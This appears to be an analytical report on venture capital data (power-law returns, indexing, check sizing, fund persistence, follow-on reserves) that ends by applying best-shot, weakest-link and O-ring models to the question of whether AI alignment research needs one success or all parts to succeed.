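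Even a complete sample can miss the few large returns that most affect the average. In *Power Laws in Venture Portfolio Construction*, Neumann examined 1,137 angel investments with an average return of 2.43x and a best result of 1,333x. He then added three companies that he admitted were cherry-picked, using rough estimates of their seed returns. Including Google (10,000x), Uber (5,000x) and WhatsApp (3,000x) raised the average to more than 18x.

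### Should an investor back every credible deal?

AngelList, an online platform through which investors back start-ups together, studied thousands of its own deals from a seven-year period. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) concluded from these records that seed investors would raise their expected return by investing in every credible deal. He compared this to buying an index fund, which holds every share in a market.

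The argument assumes a tail index of 1 or less, at which a single new winner can be worth more than all the earlier deals together. Without perfect foresight, an investor who rejects some deals will eventually reject such a winner and fall behind one who backed every deal. Othman therefore called the possible regret of missing the best deal "theoretically infinite".

Under the same model, however, the lead would alternate forever, because the selective investor will sometimes hold the record winner, with a larger share of their money in it, and will then regain the lead. If the two investors pick equally well, the model implies that the index is ahead more often, because it holds more companies and so is more likely to hold the record winner.

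The case for backing every deal depends on how poorly investors choose and on how far the tail index is below 1. Suppose a selective investor backs a tenth of a very large pool of deals and, with the same luck, each of those deals is worth k times as much as any other. At a tail index of 0.9, the investor's typical return matches that from backing every deal when k is about 1.3. At 0.7, k has to be about 3.2. If the mean is finite, any lasting advantage in selection is enough to beat backing every deal once the number of deals is large.

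Some evidence suggests that investors choose poorly at the earliest stage. *Predicting success in the worldwide start-up network* (2019) found that investors' success rates were very similar to those of random picks. Large firms that invest later, when companies have revenues and customers to examine, did better. But success rates count a modest sale and a 1,000x return equally, so they can't show whether some investors are better at finding the rare huge winner.

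Othman also simulated ten-year periods, which are closer to an investor's career than an unlimited future. Fewer than 10% of investors beat the index, even when they had some skill, though that result depends on the skill and the heaviness of the tail assumed in the simulation. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) estimated that an index of all early-stage deals would beat roughly three quarters of early-stage funds. The AngelList data favoured a power law over a lognormal, but Othman noted the "unsettling implication" of an infinite mean, that any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. No investor behaves as though that were true, and a limit on returns is enough to avoid the implication.

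AngelList stands to gain if investors accept the argument, because it earns money by running funds and a platform on which people buy into many deals. In 2019 it proposed steps to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that would let ordinary savers buy broad early-stage indexes. Othman headed the investment committee of the AngelList Quant Fund, according to The Limited Partner's podcast *Quantitative Investing in Venture Capital*. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, but both the records and the simulations come from the company.

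### Check size and access to deals

Investing the same amount in every deal also assumes that investors can't judge which deals deserve more money. *The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) tests this assumption with more than 15,000 seed investments that fund managers made through AngelList up to 2022. It compares each check with the median check the same manager wrote that year, and calls a check small if it was less than half the median and large if it was more than twice the median. It counts only a manager's first investment in each company, includes only managers with at least five seed investments that year, and measures returns before fees as of 1 July 2025.

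Large checks beat typical ones by just 1% on average. Small checks did best on average and at the 75th percentile, although slightly more of them lost money. Managers told Othman that they usually wrote a small check because other investors had taken most of the round, and seldom because they doubted the company. A small check was thus often a sign that many investors wanted the start-up. A large check could be a bad sign, since the manager may have had room to invest that much only because others had declined.

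To test for individual skill at sizing checks, he shuffled each manager's checks among the same companies 1,000 times and ranked the real portfolio against the shuffled ones. The 56 managers with at least ten seed investments both before and after the start of 2020 ranked below the 50th percentile on average in both periods. The correlation between a manager's two rankings was −0.12. Only three managers were above the 60th percentile both times, compared with about nine expected if the rankings had been evenly spread and unrelated. With only 56 managers, a weak positive correlation of up to about 0.15 remains possible, but the test provides no evidence that some managers reliably know which companies deserve larger checks.

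The results on small checks point to a problem with the indexing strategy. If the best seed rounds are the hardest to get into, an investor who tries to buy everything will get small amounts of the best companies and as much as they like of the rest. Their return would be lower than that of an index that holds every company equally. On 18 September 2026 AngelList published another article by Othman, *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*. The title suggests that he no longer thinks investors can carry out the 2019 strategy, but he may still believe that a complete index would beat selective investors.

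Foundations rarely compete to fund a project, so a small grant is not a sign of a strong project in the way that a small check can be a sign of a strong company. The shuffling test is more relevant to grant-makers who vary the size of their grants according to their confidence, although it covered only investors who already thought every company in their portfolio was worth backing.

### How many companies are enough?

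Neumann also simulated portfolios of different sizes. He assumed that a third of companies return nothing, a third return 1x, and a third follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.98 and a minimum of 1x. The table shows the chance that a portfolio of equal investments returns at least each multiple.

| Companies | 1x | 2x | 3x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 29% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
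| 20 | 80% | 34% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 40 | 92% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 57% | 30% | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 95% | 52% | 18% | 6% |

Expanding a portfolio from ten companies to forty cuts the chance of losing money from 32% to 8%, but hardly changes the chance of a 10x return. The median return rises slowly with portfolio size, reaching 2x somewhere between 70 and 85 companies and 3x at a little under 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in size adds about 1x.

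These gains at high multiples depend on the infinite mean. If we keep Neumann's model but use the European tail index of 1.45, the average return is about 1.4x, and the chance of reaching 5x falls from roughly 1.4% with 20 companies to 0.7% with 100. More investments would still reduce the chance of a loss, but only because the average is above 1x. The European exits averaged 1.16x before fees. If fees were larger than that 0.16x gain, a broad portfolio of similar investments would almost certainly make a small loss.

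The model also predicts more funds with very high returns than Neumann could find. Union Square Ventures' 2004 fund of about 25 companies returned 14x, and about one fund in 33 matches or beats that return in his simulation. He suggested that successful firms might dilute their early returns by investing again at later stages. A thinner tail than he assumed would also explain the shortage. He warned that the division into thirds was a rule of thumb and that the tail index needed more research.

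Simulations like his also assume that companies succeed or fail independently. Othman (2026) reports in *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?* that start-up valuations move in persistent waves, and Prencipe found that write-offs peaked in recessions. Buying a hundred companies in one boom therefore protects an investor less than the table suggests.

Neumann preferred a small portfolio, even though his own figures favoured a large one. He believed that investors improve a company's chances by helping it, and that nobody can help 100 companies as well as 20. In his model, the larger portfolio raises the chance of a 5x return only from about 9% to 13%, so a modest loss of quality would cancel the gain. The investor Peter Thiel opposes large portfolios because he thinks few companies deserve real conviction. Dave McClure, who founded 500 Startups, a firm known for making many small investments,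 argued that a fund needs at least 50 to 100 companies if one or two in a hundred become enormous successes. At a success rate of 1%, even a fund with 100 companies has only a 63% chance of holding at least one such success. All three men had a business reason to favour the portfolio size they recommended.

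## Venture capital data: does past success predict future success?

A small portfolio suits an investor who can choose better than chance, and the most obvious guide is past success. Persistence is the tendency of those who did well before to do well again. Managers who trade public shares show almost none, but in 2005 the economists Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar found substantial persistence in venture capital. A venture firm raises a series of funds, each lasting about ten years, from backers such as pension funds and university endowments. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) cites a correlation of nearly 0.7, reported by Kaplan and Schoar, between the returns of one venture fund and the same firm's next.

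Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, repeated the test with better data. Other researchers had found flaws in Kaplan and Schoar's database. The newer data come from the accounting records of the funds' backers and cover 1,408 American venture funds that began between 1984 and 2015, with results through 2020. For 765 of these funds, the data include the performance of the firm's previous fund.

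Among successors to top-quartile funds (the best quarter of those that began in the same year), 45.1% also reached the top quartile and 12.2% fell to the bottom one. Among successors to bottom-quartile funds, 10% reached the top quartile and 44% stayed in the bottom one. If past results did not predict future ones, all four figures would be about 25%.

A high repeat rate can occur even when no firm has more ability than the others. Korteweg and Sorensen (2015), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, imagine an industry in which half the firms always gain or lose 10% and the other half always gain or lose 25%, each with even odds. Whatever quartile a firm's fund is in, its next fund then lands in the same quartile half the time, although all firms have the same average return. But in that industry top-quartile funds would also be followed by bottom-quartile ones half the time,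 which rarely happens in the real data.

### Measuring a fund against the stock market

Harris and colleagues mainly use the "public market equivalent", which compares a fund with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Suppose a fund takes $100 from its backers and pays them $300 ten years later, after fees. If $100 in the index would have grown to $200, the fund's public market equivalent is 300/200, or 1.5. When a fund has many payments, the analyst grows each one at the index's rate to a common end date, then divides the total paid out by the total paid in. Companies the fund still owns count at their estimated value. A result above 1 means the backers did better than they would have in the index.

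| Previous fund's quartile | Next fund, sorted by final results | Next fund, sorted by results known at fundraising | The same, funds from 2001 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.22 | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Second | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Third | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| None (a first fund) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

Nobody could have used the first column of results to choose a fund. A venture firm usually raises its next fund three to five years into the life of its current one, or earlier, when it still owns most of its companies and can only estimate their value. If one of them goes public in the eighth year, it raises the current fund's final rank long after investors had to decide about the next fund. Both funds may also own the same company, whose success would then improve both results.

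Harris and colleagues ranked venture funds by the performance backers could see when the firm raised its next fund. Successors of top-quartile funds returned 1.81 times the public market, and successors of bottom-quartile funds returned 1.01 times. For funds from 2001 on, the figures were 1.37 and 1.05. In that later period, a backer who chose only firms with top-quartile records would have earned about 8% more over the life of a fund than one who backed every firm with a known record. First-time funds returned 1.45 times the market, but the difference from 1.37 is not statistically significant. Almost a third of first-time funds ended in the bottom quartile, so their average depends on some very large winners. Experienced investors who had left established firms may have started many of these funds.

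Persistence in venture capital has therefore weakened but not disappeared. By the same test, it did disappear after 2000 among buyout funds, which buy whole established companies. Harris and colleagues also find persistence between venture funds when they skip a fund. If a firm's previous fund had done twice as well against the market by the time the firm raised a new one, the new fund did about 27% better. If the fund before the previous one had done twice as well, the new fund did about 17% better. Funds that far apart seldom own the same companies, so shared holdings are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

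### Good places, good times and access to deals

Nanda and colleagues studied individual investments instead of whole funds. Of the companies that American venture firms invested in from 1961 to 2008, about 20% had gone public by 2016. Each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments predicted that the share of its later investments going public would be about 1.6 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 8%.

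About half of this came from where and when the firms invested. When Nanda and colleagues compared firms only with others that had invested in the same year, state, industry and stage of company, the effect fell to 0.8 points. Some firms had invested in a booming industry, such as the internet in the late 1990s, and stayed there while the boom lasted.

To explain the other half, they looked at companies that other investors had backed in the same segments at the same time, instead of each firm's own early results. A firm's skill at choosing or advising companies cannot explain the success of companies it never backed. Yet firms that started in segments where other investors' companies did well had more success later, by about as much as firms whose own first investments did well. The successful firms were also no better than others at picking good segments when they entered ones that were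 new to them.

Early success did change which deals firms made. Firms that started well invested with more partners, became better connected to other investors, and made fewer investments in a company's first funding round, when its prospects are hardest to judge. These changes account for 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained within segments. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a good start mainly improves access to deals. Founders and other investors want to work with a firm that has a winning record, so it sees more deals, and founders will accept a lower price from it. Dixon, whose figures on the best funds' losses appeared earlier, has estimated that success is about 10% picking companies and 90% finding the right deals and getting founders to choose your firm.

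The case for access is indirect, because the data do not show which deals each firm was offered. The rate of public offerings is an imperfect measure of profit. A firm that moves to later rounds will see more of its companies go public, since many weak ones have already failed, but it usually pays more for its shares. Like other success rates, this rate also can't show whether a firm is good at finding the rare huge winner.

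The advantage also fades. After roughly the 60th company a firm invested in, which for a typical firm means its third or fourth fund, early winners did no better than others. This is partly because unsuccessful firms dropped out, but mostly because strong and weak firms moved back towards the average.

### Separating skill from luck

Korteweg and Sorensen tried to estimate how much firms differ in their lasting ability to earn returns. They begin with an example in which 60 firms make two investments each and half of the 120 investments succeed. If only luck were involved, about 15 firms would have no successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have two. If the actual split is 20, 20 and 20, more firms are at the extremes than luck would produce, so some must have better odds than others.

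The even split could arise if firms' true chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In that case, a firm with two successes in two investments has a 75% chance of succeeding on its next one. But the chance that it belongs to the best third of firms is only 70%, even though the differences between firms are very large.

They applied the same reasoning to 842 venture funds that had started by 2001 and had sold all their holdings. Two funds of the same firm overlapped by almost six years on average, so they often went through the same booms and slumps. Korteweg and Sorensen therefore split the variance of the funds' returns, measured as logarithms over ten years, into three parts:

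- 0.24 came from lasting differences between firms.
- 0.68 came from conditions that a firm's overlapping funds share.
- 6.02 came from luck and other circumstances particular to one fund.

Lasting differences thus account for only 3.5% of the total, compared with about 18% for the citations of physicists' papers. For two funds with a typical overlap, shared conditions produce about 62% of the covariance, so much of the apparent persistence is spurious. Korteweg and Sorensen found no persistence among funds that did not overlap, but that sample was too small to rule it out.

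A venture capital firm better than three quarters of its rivals is estimated to earn, on average, about 6.6 percentage points a year more than one better than only a quarter of them, but the good firms are hard to identify. If a firm's average return over five funds is in the top quartile, there is a 37% chance that its expected future returns are too, compared with 25% for a firm chosen at random. After 50 funds, far more than any firm in the data had managed, the chance would still be only 53%.

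This does not necessarily conflict with the gap that Harris and colleagues found. A firm's record, like an NIH review score, can be a poor guide to any one choice, but using it can still raise the average result over many choices. The studies also cover different periods. Korteweg and Sorensen's funds date from before 2002, and even within that period persistence was weaker in the later half.

### Partners and reputations

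*Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf) followed individual investors as they moved between firms. It found differences in skill even among partners at the same firm at the same time, and estimated that the partner matters two to five times as much as the firm in explaining investment results. These differences point towards skill, since partners at one firm share its name, money and network.

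However, partners at the same firm do not share everything. Founders often want a particular partner on their board, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that partners keep their own access to deals when they change firms. Tracking partners from job to job shows that something about the person lasts, but that could be their reputation, their judgement or both.

*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) isolates the effect of reputation more directly. It reconstructs the method behind the Midas List, Forbes's annual ranking of the top 100 venture investors, and compares investors who narrowly made the list with those who narrowly missed it. In the following years, the number of successful investments made by the narrow winners was about 10% above average. The gain came from new investments, while companies they had already backed did no better. A place on the list cannot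 have made anyone a better judge of start-ups, so Jackson and Strebulaev attribute most of the gain to better access. Their reconstruction correctly identified only about 60% of the American investors on the list, so it does not cleanly separate narrow winners from narrow losers.

They also found evidence of skill. Investors with five earlier successes were about seven percentage points more likely to succeed with their next investment, and education and work experience helped predict who did well over a career. The top 5% of investors earned about 90% of the profits, but this is weak evidence of skill when returns are so unequal. If every investor made one investment and returns followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1, the luckiest 5% would receive 76% of the proceeds.

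### What a record is worth to a funder

How a funder should use an applicant's record depends on why the applicant succeeded. If success came from being in the right field at the right time, the funder should compare applicants with others who worked on the same topic in the same years, and give little weight to a good record in a field that has since cooled. If it came from skill, the funder should keep backing the person, even if they move to a new institution. It should also consider other evidence, such as how the applicant chose problems and what colleagues say about their judgement, because even five results are weak evidence of skill when luck matters as much as it does in venture capital.

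Access is harder to deal with because it is a form of cumulative advantage. Suppose every venture firm has the same 20% chance of a public offering on each investment. About 12% of firms will have four or more offerings among their first ten investments, and about 11% will have none. If each early offering itself raises the later success rate by 0.8 percentage points, as the comparison within segments suggests, the first group's later success rate will be at least three points higher than the second's.

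An investor can profit from a firm's access to good deals, however the firm gained it. A research funder may gain much less from a famous researcher's ability to attract excellent students, because those students might have done equally good work elsewhere. The funder can reduce this problem by giving less weight to prizes and earlier grants, and by keeping some money for newcomers.

A foundation may know more than outsiders about its own grantees. Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Vissing-Jorgensen (2014), in *Informational Hold-Up and Performance Persistence in Venture Capital*, argue that a fund's existing backers learn whether its managers were skilled or lucky, while outsiders see only the returns. They estimate that up to 68.7% of venture firms lack skill. In their model, if the existing backers refuse to support the next fund, outsiders take the refusal as a sign of low skill and also decline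 to invest. Other funders might similarly doubt a researcher's skill when a foundation stops supporting them. If the foundation stopped for unrelated reasons, such as a change of strategy, it should tell other funders.

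## Venture capital data: does follow-on money earn more?

A venture firm knows its own companies better than outsiders do, and keeping money in reserve lets it act on that knowledge. Lord and Mirabile (*To Follow-On or Not to Follow-On*, 2019) compare an early check to an option, since it lets the investor watch the company closely and gives them the right to add money once it shows promise. By the second round, they write, an investor has seen how the founders spend money, whom they hire, whether customers buy and how competitors react.

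An investor's first impression may be a poor substitute for that information. In Tremendous' *Reserves Lead to Eye Popping Returns New Data Shows* (2024), an angel investor recalls writing 11 first checks in 2022 with a gut feeling about which companies would do best. The companies the investor felt surest about were disappointing, while some that inspired only moderate confidence grew quickly. This investor keeps half the available money in reserve and writes second checks only to the best 15–25% of companies.

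The difficulty is that other investors can see much of the same good news, so the company charges more for its shares.

### The price of good news

Suppose a company is valued at $10 million. It has a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. A year later, its sales have grown fast, its chance of success is 8%, and its valuation is $40 million.

| | First check | After the good news |
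|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $10 million | $40 million |
| Chance of becoming worth $1 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Expected value of the company | $20 million | $80 million |
| Expected multiple | 2x | 2x |
| Multiple if the company succeeds | 100x | 25x |

Success is now four times as likely, but the price has also risen fourfold, so the second check has the same expected multiple as the first. (The example ignores dilution, which would lower the return on the first check.) The later investment is safer. Twenty independent first checks have a 33% chance of including a billion-dollar company, compared with 81% for twenty later checks. A risk-averse investor would prefer the later checks, while one who cares only about expected return would be indifferent. A grant-maker does not face this rising price when renewing a project.

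Follow-on money earns more than this only if the firm knows something that the price does not reflect. Suppose half the companies with good news have a 12% chance of success and the other half have 4%, but outsiders cannot tell them apart and value them all at $40 million. A firm that can tell them apart earns an expected 3x on the better half and avoids the weaker half, which returns an expected 1x. A firm that cannot, and so backs them all equally, earns an expected 2x. If the better companies have limited room for new money, so that this firm gets only half the shares it wants in them but all it wants in the weaker ones, its expected multiple falls to about 1.7x.

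Start-up prices seem to rise by roughly as much as reaching the next funding round justifies. Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, reports in *Is Series A the Worst Place to Invest Right Now* that valuations typically triple between the seed round and the Series A, the first large round after it. Carta's *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* reports that 32.6% of companies that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019 had reached a Series A two years later. If the rest were worth nothing, the average company that reached a Series A would be worth about 3.1 times the average seed company, which is very close to the typical rise in price. This calculation is rough, since some companies take longer than two years and others are sold without raising another round. But it suggests that an investor gains little from knowing only that a company has reached its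 Series A.

Some investors argue against follow-on checks by comparing multiples on a company that succeeds. Small Bets' *The follow-on investing myths costing you money* gives the example of a company that sells for $50 million. Someone who invested at a valuation of $1 million earns 50x, and someone who invested at $10 million earns 5x. Neumann built a fuller model in *AIPP Data Modeling Angel Investing* (2013), published on his blog, Reaction Wheel. For companies sold after their Series B, the mean multiple was 10.2 for an investor who wrote only a first check and 4.7 for one who followed on in every round.

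Both comparisons include only companies that reached a sale, so they overstate the disadvantage of following on. In the table above, a successful company returns 100x on the first check and 25x on the second, yet both checks have the same expected multiple. Losses on the many companies that never reach a second round offset the first check's higher return on successes.

### Rounds that only existing investors fund

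If private knowledge were enough to beat the price, it should be most useful in an inside round, where only existing investors put in money and no newcomer competes for the shares. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2015) compared inside rounds with outside rounds, which bring in at least one new investor. Companies that raised inside rounds were more likely to fail and less likely to go public, and they returned lower multiples of the cash invested. The strong link between inside rounds and poor outcomes remained after the researchers considered three other explanations: investors escalating their commitment to poor companies, errors in measuring returns, and companies getting too little capital.

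*Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012) covers 45 Silicon Valley start-ups sold in 2003 or 2004. These companies had raised 90 follow-on rounds, 26 of which were inside rounds. Of the 21 companies with at least one inside round, four (19%) sold at a profit for their investors, compared with 12 of the 24 others (50%). Almost all the founders said their investors had encouraged them to look for outside money, and with two exceptions the companies used inside rounds only when they could not get outside money on acceptable terms.

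Broughman and Fried wanted to know whether insiders exploited founders by buying shares too cheaply. They divided each company's valuation in its last round by its later sale price. The ratio was generally close to 1 for outside rounds and often above 2 for inside rounds. Insiders therefore paid too much, if anything, perhaps because a low price could have led founders to sue. All 45 companies were eventually sold, and many had raised money as the internet bubble collapsed. But when they checked a random sample of American start-ups with more varied outcomes, they again found that inside rounds tended to follow falling valuations and precede worse results.

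These studies show that outside interest is a good sign, but they don't show that follow-on funding is a bad investment. Existing investors usually join outside rounds too, so a lot of follow-on money goes to the better group, the companies with outside interest.

An inside round can also make sense even if the new shares are expected to lose money. Suppose a firm owns 30% of a company that will close unless it receives $2 million. With the money, the company has a 25% chance of selling for $20 million, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The firm buys new shares equal to 20% of the company, which reduces its old stake to 24%. The new shares have an expected value of $1 million, half of what they cost. But the old stake, which would have been worthless without the round, now has an expected value of $1.2 million. The firm's expected gain is therefore $200,000. A researcher who measured only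 the return on the new shares would record an expected loss.

### Attachment to past choices

The firm in that example is right to count the value it can still save, but not the money it originally paid, which it cannot recover whatever it does. Investors find it hard to separate the two. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), Wilson admits that when USV followed on to protect money it had already invested, the new investment was usually "marginal or outright bad". USV therefore tries to judge each check by the return on the new money alone.

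*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examines how American venture firms decide whether to stop investing in a company, using a qualitative study of the investment process and data on investments between 1989 and 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were declining. Guler suggests that politics within the firm and pressure from co-investors and the fund's own backers lead firms to keep investing.

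Lower risk, as well as attachment, could explain why investors stop less often. Companies that have survived several rounds fail less often. In PitchBook's *VC Returns by Series*, the failure rate fell from 23.6% at Series A to 10.8% at Series E, although the data probably miss some failures. Investors might accept a lower expected return in exchange for this lower risk.

Guler's companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), found that a venture capital firm's experience and its distance from a company helped explain how it handled unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler infers that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress. A fund with reserves needs to recognise both, because money spent on a failing company is unavailable for a better one.

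### Evidence that favours follow-on rounds

Data from angel groups, whose members invest together, point the other way. In The Diligent Observer Podcast's *Breaking Down the 2025 Angel Funders Report*, John Harbison of the Angel Capital Association describes an analysis by Launchpad, a group that tracks every investment its members make. Second rounds earned the most, followed by third and fourth rounds, and first rounds earned less. Harbison says this is because fewer companies fail after a second round, and because investors had paid so much in the first round that the price barely rose in the next.

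Follow-on money would be more attractive if valuations rose less between rounds, as the example predicts. The podcast's host cites median valuations for angel deals of about $4 million before the seed stage and $32 million at Series B in 2021, compared with $10 million and $19 million in the newest report. A Series B investor paid eight times as much as the earliest investors for the same share in 2021, but only about twice as much in the newer data. If the chance of success more than doubles between the two stages, waiting earns more. However, these medians cover different companies, and the most promising ones may have little need for angel money by Series B.

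Launchpad's result comes from a single group. Lord and Mirabile, who run it, also founded Seraf, the software that holds the group's records, and they declare a bias towards follow-on investing. They observed that experienced angels put 50% to 80% of their money into second and later checks, but this doesn't show whether doing so pays. They also suggest that a successful investor should have put at least twice as much money into the average winner as into the average failure. That is a weak test of judgement, because successful companies raise more rounds, so an investor who followed on every time might pass it too.

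Primary Venture Partners, a venture firm, analysed more than 150 mature funds with strong returns. Tremendous reports that the "great" funds returned 18x on average and held about 40% of their money in reserve, while the "good" funds returned 3.5x and held less than 20%. The sample contains no poorly performing funds, so we can't tell how many funds with large reserves did badly. Large reserves could also be a result of success, since a fund that owns an outstanding company has more reason to keep investing in it.

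Reserves are unlikely to explain much of the gap. If the great funds' first checks had earned 3.5x, the 40% they held in reserve would have had to earn about 40x to bring the average to 18x. The great funds must have chosen much better companies at the start, unless their second checks did extraordinarily well.

### What reserves do to a whole fund

In *Dirty Secret* (2022), Sapphire Ventures, which invests in other firms' venture funds, describes a hypothetical fund that puts $2 million into each of 25 companies. One returns 90x, another 25x, and the rest average 1x. The fund earns 5.5x before fees and 4.0x after fees and the managers' share of profits. The managers then add another $50 million for follow-on investments.

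| Use of the second $50 million | Multiple on reserves | Fund's multiple after fees |
|---|---|---|
| No reserves | – | 4.0x |
| Half in the three best companies, half in companies that disappoint | 8.6x | 5.0x |
| Equal amounts in all 17 companies that raise a Series A | 3.4x | 3.3x |
| The same approach, but missing the best company | Not given | 2.5x |

Since the reserves equal the first checks in size, they raise the fund's multiple only if they earn more than 5.5x before fees. That bar is very high because the example starts with a portfolio as successful as the best ones Sapphire has backed. A manager deciding between a second check and a new company should compare the second check's return with that of an average new company. The European exits described earlier averaged 1.16x, so reserves that earned 3.4x would have been an excellent use of money, even though they lower this fund's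 multiple.

In the same calculation, reserves that return 2x lower the fund's multiple after fees from 4.0x to 2.7x but raise the managers' share of the profits from $44 million to $55 million. Managers therefore have a reason to hold reserves even when their backers would do better without them. Sapphire is a backer, so it has the opposite interest.

*VC Reserves for Follow-On Can Hurt More Than Help* (Walker, 2026) uses Carta's records of 547 start-ups that raised a Series B in 2018. About 39% were never worth more than at that round, and 66% were never worth more than twice that valuation. Walker concludes that reaching Series A or B is "not much of an indicator of eventual outcomes".

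Walker's data do not show that Series B investments were poor. The average return depends mostly on the 34% of companies that more than doubled in value. If those companies returned 5x on average and the rest returned 0.8x, the overall average would be 2.2x. Disappointing results are also common among first investments, as the European exits show. To make his case, Walker would need the average return on these Series B investments and on new seed investments made in the same year.

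### The practitioners' dispute

Much of the debate over reserves is opinion from people who manage funds or sell services to investors. Walker would reserve about 10% of a fund. Lord and Mirabile say an angel choosing between a promising company they have already backed and a promising new one should usually invest in both. New York Angels' *Follow-On Lessons* argues that second checks diversify a portfolio, because different rounds of one company have different risks and returns. That protects an investor against paying too much in one round, but the investor still loses both checks if the company fails.

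Walk, whose July 2026 argument against reserves is described above, used to accept the conventional view that investors who take their full pro-rata share do at least slightly better. He now reports that founders and new investors often ignore a small fund's right to buy more shares, or press it to buy fewer. The fund may then get its full allocation mainly in companies that fewer investors want, like the firm in the example whose return fell to 1.7x.

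Walk also thinks a fund's reputation suffers little when it doesn't follow on, whereas Wilson wrote in 2015 that reputation matters because the industry is a small world. If investors write second checks to protect relationships, those checks may earn less than new investments and still be worthwhile for the firm.

Walk would follow on in two cases. He would back companies that he believes in far more than the market does, and he would take his pro-rata share if he and the market agree about a company and he expects it to grow another 50x or 100x. If the market is more enthusiastic than he is, he would decline or let outside investors use the opportunity.

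### Designs that could settle the question

Three kinds of comparison would help to separate the value of information from price, selection and attachment.

The simplest test is to compare a second check with a new investment at the prices investors paid. Othman (2019), in *Should Seed Investors Follow On?*, made this comparison using AngelList's records and 10,000 simulations. One simulated investor never followed on, another always did at Series A, and a third did so only if the seed investment had at least doubled in value. This design accounts for price, and its fixed rules keep an investor's attachment to a company from influencing decisions. However, everyone in the round can see that a valuation has doubled, so the simulation can't measure what an investor knows privately. The method also needs complete records of failed seed companies. Othman argued in 2025 that PitchBook adds many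 seed rounds only after a company has become visible. Missing failures would make first checks look better than they were and second checks look worse by comparison.

To measure existing investors' private knowledge, a researcher could take rounds of the same stage, year and valuation and compare those in which these investors bought more than their pro-rata share with those in which they bought less. If the companies they favoured did better, the investors knew something the price did not reflect. The researcher would also need to know how many shares each investor was offered, because an investor might buy few shares out of doubt or because few were available. Such records are hard to get, and Broughman and Fried could not find out exactly how much each firm invested in each round. Othman's analysis of check sizes found no lasting skill, but it covered only first investments, so managers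 might still judge better after watching a company for a year or two.

The best test of a partner's attachment to companies is a change of partner for a reason unrelated to those companies, such as retirement. If the successor stops funding companies more often and those companies go on to do badly, the first partner was probably too attached to them. If they do well elsewhere, the successor may have known less about them.

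## Models of how results combine: does alignment need one success or every part to hold?

A venture fund adds up its returns, so a failed company costs the fund only the money it invested. Research results may not add up this way. If an AI system is safe only when several things all work, an excellent result on one may be worth nothing while another is missing.

### Sums, best shots, weakest links and products

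Economists have studied this problem in public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists usually treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, and he described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. This rule tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

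Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defenses. The city's safety might depend on the total work put into one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls.

Voluntary contributors usually supply too little of a public good, because each can benefit from what the others pay for. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule than under simple addition, because people can wait for somebody else to succeed. It is milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody gains by letting their own part fail. If alignment is a best-shot problem, a charitable funder may therefore have a larger gap to fill.

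Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a model in which the qualities of the parts multiply. He named it after the seals that failed at the temperature of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, destroying a craft with thousands of other components. In the model, making a product takes n tasks, and the quality q of each task is the share of the product's full value that remains after that task. Output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. With ten tasks done at 95% quality, the product keeps 60% of its value, and at 90% it keeps only 35%. Quantity can't replace quality in the model, so two mediocre chefs can't do the job of one good chef.

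Good parts also make other good parts more valuable. Suppose two products each need four tasks, and there are four workers with a quality of 90% and four with a quality of 50%. If the good workers make one product and the poor workers make the other, the two together are worth 0.72 of a perfect product. If each product gets two good workers and two poor ones, the total is 0.41. Kremer uses this result to explain why firms tend to hire people of similar skill. But the advantage of grouping good workers disappears if both products must work, because the chance of that is all eight qualities multiplied together, 4.1%, however the workers are arranged.

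### Four efforts with a 30% chance each

Suppose four independent research efforts each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the chance that all four do is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. When each effort either succeeds or fails, the weakest-link and multiplicative rules give the same answer.

| Efforts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 30% | 76% | 0.8% |
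| Three at 30%, one at 60% | 86% | 1.6% |
| Five at 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Three at 90%, one at 30% | 99.93% | 22% |
| Three at 90%, one at 60% | 99.96% | 44% |

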